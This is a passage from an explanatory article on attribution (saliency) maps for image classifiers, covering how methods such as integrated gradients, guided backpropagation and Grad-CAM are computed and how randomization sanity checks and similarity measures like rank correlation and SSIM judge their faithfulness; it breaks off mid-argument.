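# Sanity checks and failure modes of attribution maps in vision models

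## What an attribution map is and how two maps are compared

An attribution map, also known as a saliency map or heatmap, is an image-sized array of scores. Each score measures how much one pixel or region contributed to an image classifier's output. Software usually shows the scores as colours. A map for the class "dog", for example, might highlight the animal's muzzle. Developers use attribution maps to debug classifiers and look for bias. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, suggested that a map over a medical image could help a doctor understand a model's strengths and weaknesses and compensate for them.

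All of these uses depend on faithfulness, meaning that the map reflects what the model used, whether or not it looks plausible to a person. Some popular methods produce convincing maps that hardly change when researchers erase everything the model has learned. The tests that detect this problem compare maps, so they require a definition of each method and a numerical measure of how similar two maps are.

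### From pixels to a class score

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values $x$ of an image and returns a raw score, or logit, $S_c(x)$ for every class $c$ on a fixed list. In the work described here the function is nearly always a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers (weights) that training has adjusted. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

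$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox, for example, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

A map explains one of these outputs, so a network with a thousand classes has a thousand possible maps for a single photograph, and somebody has to choose the target class. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the correct class as the usual choice. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, mapped the class with the highest score. The two choices differ exactly when the classifier is wrong, which is often when someone wants an explanation.

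An attribution map also depends on whether it explains the logit or the probability. If the dog logit above falls from 1 to −1, the cat probability rises from 0.67 to 0.84 even though the cat logit stays the same. A map of the cat probability would therefore assign importance to pixels that only lower the dog logit. Simonyan and colleagues used logits for this reason when they generated synthetic images to represent a class, and they also used logits for their maps. The formulas below use logits too, though the original formulation of integrated gradients used an output between 0 and 1.

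### How the main methods compute a map

In a linear model, $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the weight $w_i$ gives the effect of pixel $i$ on the score. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the logit. These derivatives make up the gradient map:

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

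Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole map in one backward pass. Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values and, for colour images, kept the largest one across each pixel's three channels.

**Gradient times input** multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, $x_i \cdot \partial S_c / \partial x_i$. In a linear model this product is the amount the pixel adds to the score, which is a good argument for using it. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes two side effects of the multiplication. If black is stored as 0, a black ball on a white background always gets zero attribution, even when the ball is the reason for the classification. A sharp edge in the photograph can also create an edge in the map where the gradient has none.

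The gradient map and gradient times input both fail when the score has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a one-variable function, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is the operation $\max(z, 0)$ that most of these networks apply after each layer. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so both methods assign zero attribution to the function's only variable.

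Their remedy, **integrated gradients**, averages the derivative along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, typically a black image, to the real one:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope of 1/2, times the distance of 2, gives the variable a score of 1, which is the full change in the function. In general, the scores add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness. The method needs about 20 to 300 gradient evaluations, and the resulting map depends on the baseline. Any pixel that equals its baseline value scores exactly zero.

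**SmoothGrad** deals with a different complaint, that gradient maps look like static. Smilkov and colleagues found that the derivatives can swing sharply between two images that a person cannot tell apart. They therefore average the maps of $N$ noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} M_c(x + g_n), \qquad g_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range gave the best-looking maps, and using more than about 50 copies made little further difference. The averaging can also be combined with other attribution methods.

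**Guided backpropagation**, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced, alters the backward pass itself. Take a ReLU unit that received the value $z$ on the way forward and now receives a signal $R$ from the layer above. Ordinary backpropagation lets $R$ through if $z$ was positive. Guided backpropagation demands in addition that $R$ be positive:

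$$R_{\text{out}} = \mathbf{1}[z > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R > 0] \cdot R$$

The extra condition in guided backpropagation removes signals from neurons that would lower the activation under study, which produces very clean maps. Springenberg and colleagues state that the result is no longer a true gradient. The method therefore belongs to modified backpropagation, a family of methods that send relevance back through the network by custom rules.

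**Grad-CAM** works with regions instead of pixels. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, and each filter in a layer produces a grid of activations, or feature map, $A^k$. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the last convolutional layer, where the features are most abstract but still have a position. They average the gradient of the logit over each of the $Z$ positions in a feature map to get that map's weight, and then add up the weighted maps:

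$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The final ReLU discards regions that count against the class because these probably belong to other objects. In the VGG and AlexNet networks, the result is a coarse 14 by 14 grid, which is then enlarged to the size of the image. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged grid by the guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

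Later sections also mention three other methods, outlined here. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the target logit backwards through the network, layer by layer, in proportion to each unit's contribution. Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP with one common rule gives the same map as gradient times input if the network's only nonlinearity is the ReLU. LIME masks parts of the image in many random combinations, fits a linear model to the classifier's responses, and uses the coefficients as scores. SHAP scores each feature by its Shapley value, a concept from game theory, which is the average change in output when the feature is added to those already present, taken over every possible order of adding the features.

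### Why there is no answer key

Attribution methods disagree with one another, and there are no known correct scores to check them against. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 unknown contributions, but the classifier's output gives only one number from which to infer them. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that infinitely many maps fit that number.

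Knowing the function completely would not help much either. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Integrated gradients with the baseline (0, 0) gives each variable a score of 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 1. Neither answer is wrong, because the first explains the change from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and the second explains the change from (1, 0) to (1, 1).

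Scoring a map against the parts of a picture that people mark as important can be misleading, because a classifier may rely on something no annotator would guess. In the standard example, which Wang and colleagues repeat, a network mistakes a husky for a wolf because there is snow in the background. A map that highlights the dog would score well against a human outline even though it misidentifies what the network used.

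Another approach is to delete the pixels with the highest attribution scores and measure how much the logit falls. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the damaged image may look like nothing in the training data, so the logit could fall for that reason alone. They report that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish a bad attribution method from a bad model, or either from the side effects of altering the image.

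Synthetic data let researchers choose which features carry information. In *How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?*, Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023) built datasets in which a few known features determined the class and the rest were random decoys. Neural-network methods were far from reliable at picking out the known features. However, a trained network might not use those features as intended, and results on synthetic data may not carry over to photographs.

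Many researchers have judged maps by eye. The best-known argument against doing so is in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). The paper compared attribution maps for Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, with the output of an edge detector. An edge detector is an image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions in a picture, and it uses no classifier, training data or target class. For the three pictures shown, its output looked strikingly like several of the maps. By SSIM, a similarity measure defined below, the maps from guided backpropagation and its variants were closest to the edge detector's output.

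In a companion experiment, Adebayo and colleagues blanked out everything in an image except its edges and recomputed the maps. For guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the new maps looked much like the originals.

A viewer who already knows that the picture shows a bird will see the bird's outline in the map and take it for the reason behind the label "bird". An edge detector produces the same outline without access to the classifier, so the outline is very weak evidence that a method has found the reason. But a network might rely on outlines, and then a faithful map would also look like an edge drawing. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to change the model's weights, its training labels or the target class, and measure whether the map changes.

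### Measuring how similar two maps are

**Spearman's rank correlation** compares the order in which two maps put the pixels. Rank the $n$ pixels by score in each map, and let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of pixel $i$. If no scores are tied,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

The value of $\rho$ ranges from −1, when the two maps rank the pixels in opposite orders, to 1, when they rank them in the same order. Tied pixels share the average of their ranks, and $\rho$ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists of ranks. It depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score in a map doesn't change it. It also ignores where the pixels are in the image, so shuffling the pixels of both maps in the same way doesn't change it either.

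**SSIM**, the structural similarity index, does take account of position. It compares small windows, $a$ from one map and $b$ from the same place in the other, through their means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a, b) = \frac{(2\mu_a \mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ keep the fraction stable when a window is nearly blank. The score for a pair of maps is the average over all windows, and identical maps score 1. Adebayo and colleagues used a window size of 5 and kept the signs of the attribution values. They also correlated the maps' histograms of gradients, which summarise the edge directions in each patch.

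**Top-$k$ overlap** suits a reader who looks only at the hot spots. If $T_k(A)$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels in map $A$, the overlap of two maps is

$$\frac{|T_k(A) \cap T_k(B)|}{k}$$

"Highest-scoring" can refer to the signed or the absolute score, and a result is hard to interpret without knowing which was used. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021), which applies the measure to words instead of pixels, ranks them by absolute score and takes the top half.

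### How the treatment of signs decides the result

Whether scores are signed or absolute affects rank correlation just as much. For example, the map (4, −3, 1, 0) of a four-pixel image can be compared with its negative, (−4, 3, −1, 0), in which evidence for the class becomes evidence against it and vice versa.

| Scores kept | First map | Second map | Spearman correlation | Same top pixel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
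| Signed | (4, −3, 1, 0) | (−4, 3, −1, 0) | −1 | No |
| Absolute | (4, 3, 1, 0) | (4, 3, 1, 0) | +1 | Yes |
| Positive only | (4, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 3, 0, 0) | about −0.54 | No |

If the signs are kept, and rank 1 is the lowest score, the pixels have ranks (4, 1, 3, 2) in the first map and (1, 4, 2, 3) in the second. The squared differences add up to 20, and the formula gives $1 - 120/60 = -1$. Taking absolute values makes the maps identical, so their correlation is 1. If negative scores are set to zero, ties appear: the ranks are (4, 1.5, 3, 1.5) and (2, 4, 2, 2), and their correlation is $-2/\sqrt{13.5}$, or about −0.54. The differences between these results come entirely from how negative scores are handled, which many people would regard as a matter of display.

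Each of these treatments is reasonable in some cases. Smilkov and colleagues found signs informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. For ImageNet photographs, absolute values gave clearer pictures, perhaps because the sign depends on context. For example, the gradient can be negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one. Ancona and colleagues left absolute gradient maps out of their comparison because they cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Grad-CAM keeps only the positive part by design.

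Two papers have disagreed over how to compare maps. In an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported that networks with random weights gave maps similar to those of trained networks, both visually and numerically. In *A Note about*, a reply to that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced this finding to two choices in the analysis: ignoring the signs of the attributions and, for integrated gradients, counting pixels that score zero in both maps only because they match the baseline.

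Such pixels can greatly inflate the correlation between two maps. The absolute maps (4, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 4) have a Spearman correlation of −1. Adding three background pixels that score zero in both raises the correlation to about +0.74, because the background ranks last in both maps. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs and removed such pixels, the integrated gradients maps of the random and the trained network were uncorrelated. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which replaced the workshop paper, reports rank correlations both with and without signs.

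## Testing maps by randomizing the model's weights or the training labels

An edge detector gives the same output for an image regardless of which classifier is being explained. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of whether an attribution method is also insensitive to the model. The weight randomization test compares the method's maps for a trained network with its maps for the same network after the learned weights are replaced with random numbers. The label randomization test compares its maps for a network trained on the correct labels with its maps for one trained on shuffled labels.

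Both tests look for invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that don't alter a method's maps. Every method has some invariances, and whether one matters depends on the task. Maps that stay the same when the learned weights are randomized cannot help a developer find a fault in what a classifier has learned. Adebayo and colleagues give a medical example for the label test. If a model trained on randomly assigned diagnoses produces the same maps of CT scans as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps explain nothing about how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

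### Randomizing the weights

For a linear function of two variables, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient map is the pair $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights always give a new map. In a deep network the dependence is harder to see, and the test examines it in steps:

1. Compute the map of an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which produces the logits, with random numbers, and compute the map again.
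3. Do the same to the next layer down, keeping the layers above it random, and continue until no learned weights are left.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

In cascading randomization, researchers randomize a network's layers one after another, without restoring the earlier ones, to see how a map changes as the network loses more of what it has learned. To find out which layers the map depends on, they use independent randomization, in which they randomize each layer separately and keep the trained weights in all the others.

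Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on one large network and several small ones. The large one was Inception v3, which ranks the correct class among its top five for 93.9 per cent of ImageNet test images. Its layers are grouped into blocks of filters of different sizes, so the cascade went block by block, in 17 steps. The small networks were trained on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. They were convolutional networks with two convolutional layers, and multilayer perceptrons, which have no sliding filters and connect every unit to all units in the next layer. On MNIST, the convolutional network reached a test accuracy of 99.2 per cent and the perceptron 98.7 per cent. The random weights came from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

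For every network, the researchers computed the rank correlation between the original and new maps, once using signed values and once using absolute values. For ImageNet, they added structural similarity (SSIM) and the correlation between the maps' histograms of gradients, which describe edge directions. These two measures suit natural images better than digits. A method passes if its maps change substantially and fails if they stay similar. The paper sets no numerical threshold, so borderline cases are a matter of judgement. As a baseline, the researchers also compared real maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise, and the average similarity was within 0.005 of zero on all four measures.

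### Which maps changed

The gradient map and Grad-CAM changed as the randomization proceeded. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change on any of the networks or datasets, even after the cascade had reached the bottom layer. Their maps also stayed almost the same under independent randomization, regardless of which layer was randomized.

The team also tested a model outside the standard datasets, an Inception v4 network trained to estimate a child's age from a bone X-ray. They computed guided backpropagation maps before and after randomizing all of the network's weights. The two sets of maps were virtually indistinguishable, although the randomized network could no longer estimate age.

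Grad-CAM's SSIM scores do not fit the favourable verdict on the method. On Inception v3, they stayed high throughout the cascade, close to those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. A likely reason is that Grad-CAM sets all negative values to zero, which leaves large parts of a map blank. If a window is blank in both maps, only the constants remain in the SSIM formula and the window scores exactly 1, regardless of the rest of the image. The favourable verdict is therefore based on the visible change in the maps and the rank correlation.

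### The split verdict on integrated gradients and gradient times input

The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depend on how one compares the maps. For a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, both maps still showed the bird's outline after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized. The absolute rank correlation, SSIM and the correlation of edge directions also remained high, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. On this last measure, the two methods were indistinguishable from the plain gradient, which passes the test.

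Randomization scrambled the signs of the scores but left the highest absolute scores in the same places. Maps are often displayed as absolute values, and someone viewing them that way would see a bird in both and have no reason to suspect that the second network was largely random.

Adebayo and colleagues traced this to the multiplication by the input. Gradient times input contains the image as a factor, and integrated gradients contains the difference between the image and the baseline. Several other methods, including a common form of LRP, also approximate the product of input and gradient. To see how much of the product comes from the image alone, they replaced the gradient with random numbers. They multiplied each ImageNet image $x$ separately by two random arrays, $u$ and $v$, and compared the products. The products remained similar even when $u$ and $v$ differed drastically, so the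 input dominated. Real gradients tend to look like noise, so the maps these methods produce may mostly show the input image.

A short calculation shows why the signed and absolute scores part company. Suppose that $u$ and $v$ are independent of each other and of the image, and that both average zero. Then, across the pixels,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(xu,\, xv) = 0, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(|xu|,\, |xv|) = \mathrm{Var}(|x|)\; E|u|\; E|v|$$

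The signed products are uncorrelated, but the absolute products have a positive covariance unless $|x|$ is the same at every pixel. This covariance grows with the variation in the image. It does not depend on any relationship between $u$ and $v$, which stand for the gradients of two unrelated networks.

The effect is largest for sparse images such as digits, where the background inflates the absolute correlation, as Sundararajan and Taly had pointed out. Suppose that a fifth of the pixels are white, with value 1, and the rest are black, with value 0. The white pixels take the top fifth of the absolute ranks in both products, but their order in one is unrelated to their order in the other. The absolute rank correlation of the two maps is about 0.98, while the signed one is about zero.

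Whether integrated gradients fails the test therefore depends on how the map is used. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021) treats the result on images as a failure and gives the same reason, that the multiplier does not depend on the model's parameters. It applies this explanation to DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP too, since they also multiply by the input. But for someone who needs to know which pixels count against a class, the signs are the important part of the map, and they did change with the weights.

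### Why a random network can still draw edges

Multiplication by the input is not the only way for an outline to survive. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a very simple network that slides a single 3 by 3 filter $w$ over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Number the filter's weights $w_1$ to $w_9$. As the filter slides along, a pixel away from the border lies under each weight once, so the gradient at that pixel is

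$$a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + \dots + a_9 w_9$$

where $a_m$ is 1 if the ReLU lets its input through when the pixel lies under weight $w_m$, and 0 if it does not. In an evenly coloured region the ReLUs are either all on or all off, so the gradient has the same value throughout. Near an edge, some are on and others off, and the gradient takes a different value there. The edge therefore shows up in the gradient map even if the filter is random. The authors suggest, tentatively, that something similar happens in networks with many layers.

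A map that does not depend on the weights can still carry information about the architecture, such as the network's use of small sliding filters. Adebayo and colleagues accept using such maps, but only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough. This rules out debugging a trained model and finding outliers in its training data.

### Randomizing the labels

The label randomization test compares two trained networks, whereas a network with random weights has not been fitted to anything. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled all the training labels, so that a picture of a 7 might carry the label 2, and trained a network on them until it gave more than 95 per cent of the training images their shuffled labels. A large network can do this by memorizing each picture's label, but it learns nothing that carries over to new pictures, and its accuracy on the test set was no better than guessing. The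 team then computed maps of the same test images with this network and with one of the same design trained on the true labels.

In the test on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, the gradient map and its SmoothGrad version changed substantially. Grad-CAM maps also changed, breaking up into more disconnected patches.

Guided backpropagation did better here than in the weight test because its maps changed visibly. But in the maps from the network trained on shuffled labels, most of the digit still had positive scores. A person who saw only one of these maps would find it plausible, because it highlights the digit's pixels.

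As before, many signs flipped in the integrated gradients and gradient times input maps, but the shape of the digit remained clear, especially on MNIST, where the background is zero. The effect also appeared on Fashion MNIST. Adebayo and colleagues thought that an analyst judging by eye could easily mistake such maps for legitimate explanations, although the network had only memorized random labels.

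They presented the tests as a first step towards stricter evaluation, not as a final judgement on existing methods. Other researchers soon tried to repair the methods. Gupta and Arora (2019) computed a map for every class, compared the maps at each pixel, and used the result to decide which pixels to remove from each map. They reported that this helped existing methods pass both tests. Later researchers questioned what passing or failing proves, but people kept using the tests and applied them to other kinds of network.

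### Object detectors

An object detector gives each object it finds in a picture a class and a bounding box. A map can therefore explain either the class or one of the box's coordinates, such as its left edge. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied both randomization tests to such maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*.

The weight test covered three detectors trained on COCO, a large dataset of everyday scenes. Faster R-CNN, SSD and the more recent EfficientDet-D0 were each combined with guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and the SmoothGrad versions of both, and their weights were randomized from the last layers backwards. The maps were evaluated with SSIM and a visual score with a maximum of 7. A method gained points if, for example, the texture of the map changed, and lost points if the map from the random network looked like the output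 of an edge detector.

Guided backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, 5 on SSD and 1 on Faster R-CNN. It scored high on EfficientDet-D0 because it differs from the ordinary gradient only at ReLU units, and that network has none, so the two methods are identical there. The low score on Faster R-CNN came from a checkerboard pattern that appeared in the maps when the weights were random. The pattern changed position, but SSIM remained high because the checkerboards looked similar. Integrated gradients scored 7, 5 and 5 on the same three detectors.

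Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the attribution method. Fifteen images and a score that relies on subjective judgement are thin evidence for such a general claim. They also report the outcome inconsistently. They write in the results that all methods pass the weight test because the maps changed to some degree, but they conclude that only EfficientDet-D0 produces maps that pass both tests. The finding about ReLUs is better supported because it follows from the definition of guided backpropagation. Conclusions about that method drawn from Inception v3 do not apply to a network without ReLUs.

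The label test used an SSD detector trained on sonar images of marine debris, with random class labels and noise added to the box coordinates. Training a detector on COCO takes a long time, so the test used the smaller sonar dataset. None of the four methods failed, although for some objects the maps differed only in intensity and texture.

### Vision transformers

Many current image classifiers are vision transformers, which split an image into patches and relate every patch to every other, whereas convolutional networks slide filters over the image. Vision transformers normally use a smooth activation function called GELU instead of ReLU. The original form of guided backpropagation only modifies gradients at ReLUs, so it has nothing to modify in these networks.

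Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, ran a weight-randomization test on two pretrained vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16, and on several ResNet and DenseNet convolutional networks. They tested the gradient map, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP, Grad-CAM and feature permutation, which shuffles patches between images and measures the change in output. They used 32 images of cats and dogs for each of three random seeds.

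Their procedure was neither cascading nor independent randomization. They reset ten randomly chosen layers at once and scored the change as

$$1 - |r|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the old and the new map. Because of the absolute value, a map that turns into its exact negative counts as unchanged. Signs that flip independently from pixel to pixel do count as a change, since they bring the correlation close to zero.

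The maps changed to a moderate or high degree for all five methods, and generally to a high degree for the two transformers. In the convolutional families, the maps usually changed more in larger networks. ResNet-101's maps changed more than ResNet-18's for every method except Grad-CAM, even though ten layers are about a tenth of ResNet-101 and more than half of ResNet-18. Pretraining also made the maps more dependent on the learned weights. These results are encouraging, but the five methods include no modified backpropagation methods, the family that did worst in 2018.

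Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, used cascading randomization on ViT-B/16 to test Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based method they use to produce maps for vision transformers. The maps changed visibly as more of the network became random, and they took this as a sign that the method depends on learned parameters. They judged the change by eye and gave no similarity scores. A visible change is reasonable evidence that the method is not completely insensitive to the weights, but it does not show how much of the original map survived. The eye can easily misjudge this, as the integrated gradients maps showed in 2018.

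### When rank correlation and SSIM disagree

The most puzzling recent result concerns SplitLRP, a new form of layer-wise relevance propagation. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, start from the identity

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b) = \max(a, b) - b$$

which allows them to rewrite a trained ReLU network $f$ as the difference of two networks, $f = g - h$, that contain only non-negative weights. The outputs stay the same. SplitLRP then propagates relevance backwards through this pair of networks. Two related methods, SplitCAM and SplitGrad, use its activations and gradients, with an additional correction that keeps the gradients from growing out of control.

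Zimmermann and Loho tested all three on VGG16, an older convolutional network. They replaced the weights of its last three layers with Gaussian noise and compared the maps before and after on several hundred ImageNet pictures. The table gives the average similarity for their own methods and some of the established ones, where a low value means the maps changed.

| Method | Signed rank correlation | Correlation of edge directions | SSIM |
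|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP (4 settings) | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.994 to 0.998 | 0.446 to 0.562 |
| Deconvolution | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.481 |
| SplitCAM (6 settings) | 0.096 to 0.729 | 0.724 to 0.804 | 0.148 to 0.319 |
| SplitGrad (6 settings) | 0.149 to 0.711 | 0.677 to 0.795 | 0.091 to 0.306 |
| Gradient | 0.416 | 0.188 | 0.353 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.102 | 0.303 | 0.584 |
| Gradient times input | 0.082 | 0.313 | 0.621 |

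SplitLRP clearly fails the test by rank correlation, because its maps kept the pixels in practically the same order after the weights at the top of the network were randomized. By SSIM, however, its maps changed a good deal. Deconvolution, an older relative of guided backpropagation, shows the same disagreement between the two measures. Gradient times input shows the opposite pattern, with a rank correlation near zero but the highest SSIM in the table, meaning that its maps changed the least by that measure.

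A change of scale could produce the pattern for SplitLRP. Suppose that randomization multiplies every score in a map by the same positive number $k$. The order of the pixels stays the same, so the rank correlation is exactly 1, and the edge directions do not change either. If the small constants are left out, SSIM becomes

$$\left(\frac{2k}{1 + k^2}\right)^2$$

For $k = 0.41$, this is about 0.5. The scale of SplitLRP maps may change in this way. SplitLRP computes a positive and a negative map, whose scores together add up to an output of the split network, and that output changes when the last layers are randomized. The test used only the positive maps, but their scale could change too. Zimmermann and Loho do not give this explanation, and it would not apply if they had brought all maps to a common scale before computing SSIM. But a map can highlight exactly the same pixels as before and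 still have an SSIM of 0.5.

Zimmermann and Loho themselves describe SplitLRP as fairly insensitive to the randomization. They attribute this to the non-negative weights, which make the values in the backward pass grow so large that changes in the last layers hardly affect the result. Of the four settings, the one that computes the map closest to the randomized layers gave the lowest similarity, which fits this explanation, though its rank correlation was still 0.999.

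The paper introducing SplitCAM and SplitGrad reports substantially lower similarities after randomization for these methods than for any established method, particularly in rank correlation and SSIM. Its results support this only for SSIM. In rank correlation, several settings of the two methods scored far above gradient times input, and one reached 0.729. SSIM alone would rank the two methods as the most sensitive and place deconvolution above integrated gradients, but the rank correlations contradict both rankings.

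## What passing or failing a randomization test shows

Rank correlation and SSIM can contradict each other, so a single similarity score may not show how much a method depends on the model. Since 2018, researchers have objected to the scores, to the way the weight randomization test alters a network, and to the images it uses. None of the critics disputes that a map should change when the model changes, but they doubt that the published scores always measure this or that they can be used to rank methods.

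### Signs, shared zeros and scaling

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, were the first to reply. They blamed absolute values and shared zeros for their method's high rank correlations on handwritten digits. To test the effect of zeros, they generated pairs of unrelated random vectors with 784 positive entries, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, and set the same entries to zero in both. With half the entries at zero, the correlation was above 0.8. Nearly 80 per cent of a typical MNIST image is black, so with a black baseline most of its pixels get zero attribution both before and after randomization.

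They then repeated the cascade on a small convolutional network, averaging over 50 images. With absolute values and all pixels included, the correlation stayed close to 1. When they left out the black pixels, it dropped to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was randomized. When they kept the signs, it fell to zero.

The plateau at 0.4 comes from the image, which integrated gradients multiplies by the averaged gradient. Sundararajan and Taly multiplied digit images by pairs of random vectors and found an average correlation of 0.424 between the absolute products, almost exactly the value the randomized networks gave. For this method, complete randomness therefore produces an absolute correlation of about 0.4 on the non-black pixels. A reader who expects zero would wrongly conclude that some of the original explanation had survived.

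Scaling can hide a change too. Software often stretches a map so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest 255. As more layers became random, the sum of the integrated gradients scores approached zero, but the stretched maps didn't show it.

The note covers one method and one dataset, and Sundararajan and Taly say they have not shown that attribution methods are trustworthy. Their objection does not explain why guided backpropagation failed, because its maps stayed similar after randomization even when Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the attributions.

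### How noise lowers a similarity score

A broader objection began with two tests that ranked attribution methods in opposite orders. An occlusion test covers the regions that a map scores highest and measures how far the model's output falls. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) ran one on three networks and 1,000 ImageNet pictures in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, replacing the 30 highest-scoring patches one after another with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although they had done worse than these methods in the weight randomization test.

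Several members of the team had helped to invent LRP and so had a stake in the outcome, but anyone can check their argument on paper. It starts with the fraction in the SSIM formula that contains the covariance $\sigma_{ab}$ between the two maps:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{ab} + c_2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2}$$

If the covariance is not negative, this fraction is smallest when the covariance is zero. The numerator is then just the small constant $c_2$, so the score is close to zero. Two maps of independent random noise have zero covariance on average, so their similarity is nearly the lowest possible. This is nearly the best possible result on the test, although the maps contain no information about any model.

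Binder and colleagues prove the same for rank correlation. Switching to the squared difference between maps doesn't help either. If both maps have a mean of zero and a mean square of 1, the average squared difference between unrelated maps is 2. The gradient and integrated gradients came close to this value.

A simple case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a method always returns the same map of an image, whatever the model, and adds fresh noise with $v$ times the variance of that map. The correlation between two of its maps is then

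$$\frac{1}{1 + v}$$

With $v = 9$ the correlation is 0.1, and a method that takes nothing from the model passes easily.

Gradients in deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, which may explain part of the good results of gradient-based methods on the randomization test. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test cannot separate the effect of randomizing the model from the noise in the method. Unlike the output of a random number generator, though, a gradient map depends on the model, because backpropagation computes it, noise included, from the weights. The argument still undermines the idea that a lower similarity score means a better explanation.

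### Why part of a faithful map should survive

The other half of the argument concerns the randomization itself. The standard cascade starts at the output, so for much of the test the lower layers are still trained. The network can then be written as

$$f(x) = g(\varphi(x))$$

where $\varphi$ stands for the trained lower layers and $g$ for the random layers above them. If $\varphi$ does not respond to a pixel, the output cannot depend on that pixel either, whatever $g$ is. A faithful method has to give the pixel a score near zero both before and after randomization, and this makes the two maps more alike.

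Binder and colleagues looked for this effect in VGG-16. They kept the weights up to layer 12 and drew five sets of random weights for the remaining layers. The LRP maps still highlighted facial features, the outline of a fish and a flagstick, but not skin, grass or the surface of a lake. A map of the activations at layer 12, which don't depend on the random layers, showed a similar pattern.

That leaves the pixels to which the trained layers do respond. Consider a neuron directly above those layers, with random weights from a normal distribution centred on zero. Some of its inputs are large activations and others small, and each large one is at least $K$ times as large as each small one. If the large activations together make a positive contribution, the probability that the small ones together contribute more is at most

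$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi} \arctan\left(K \sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right)$$

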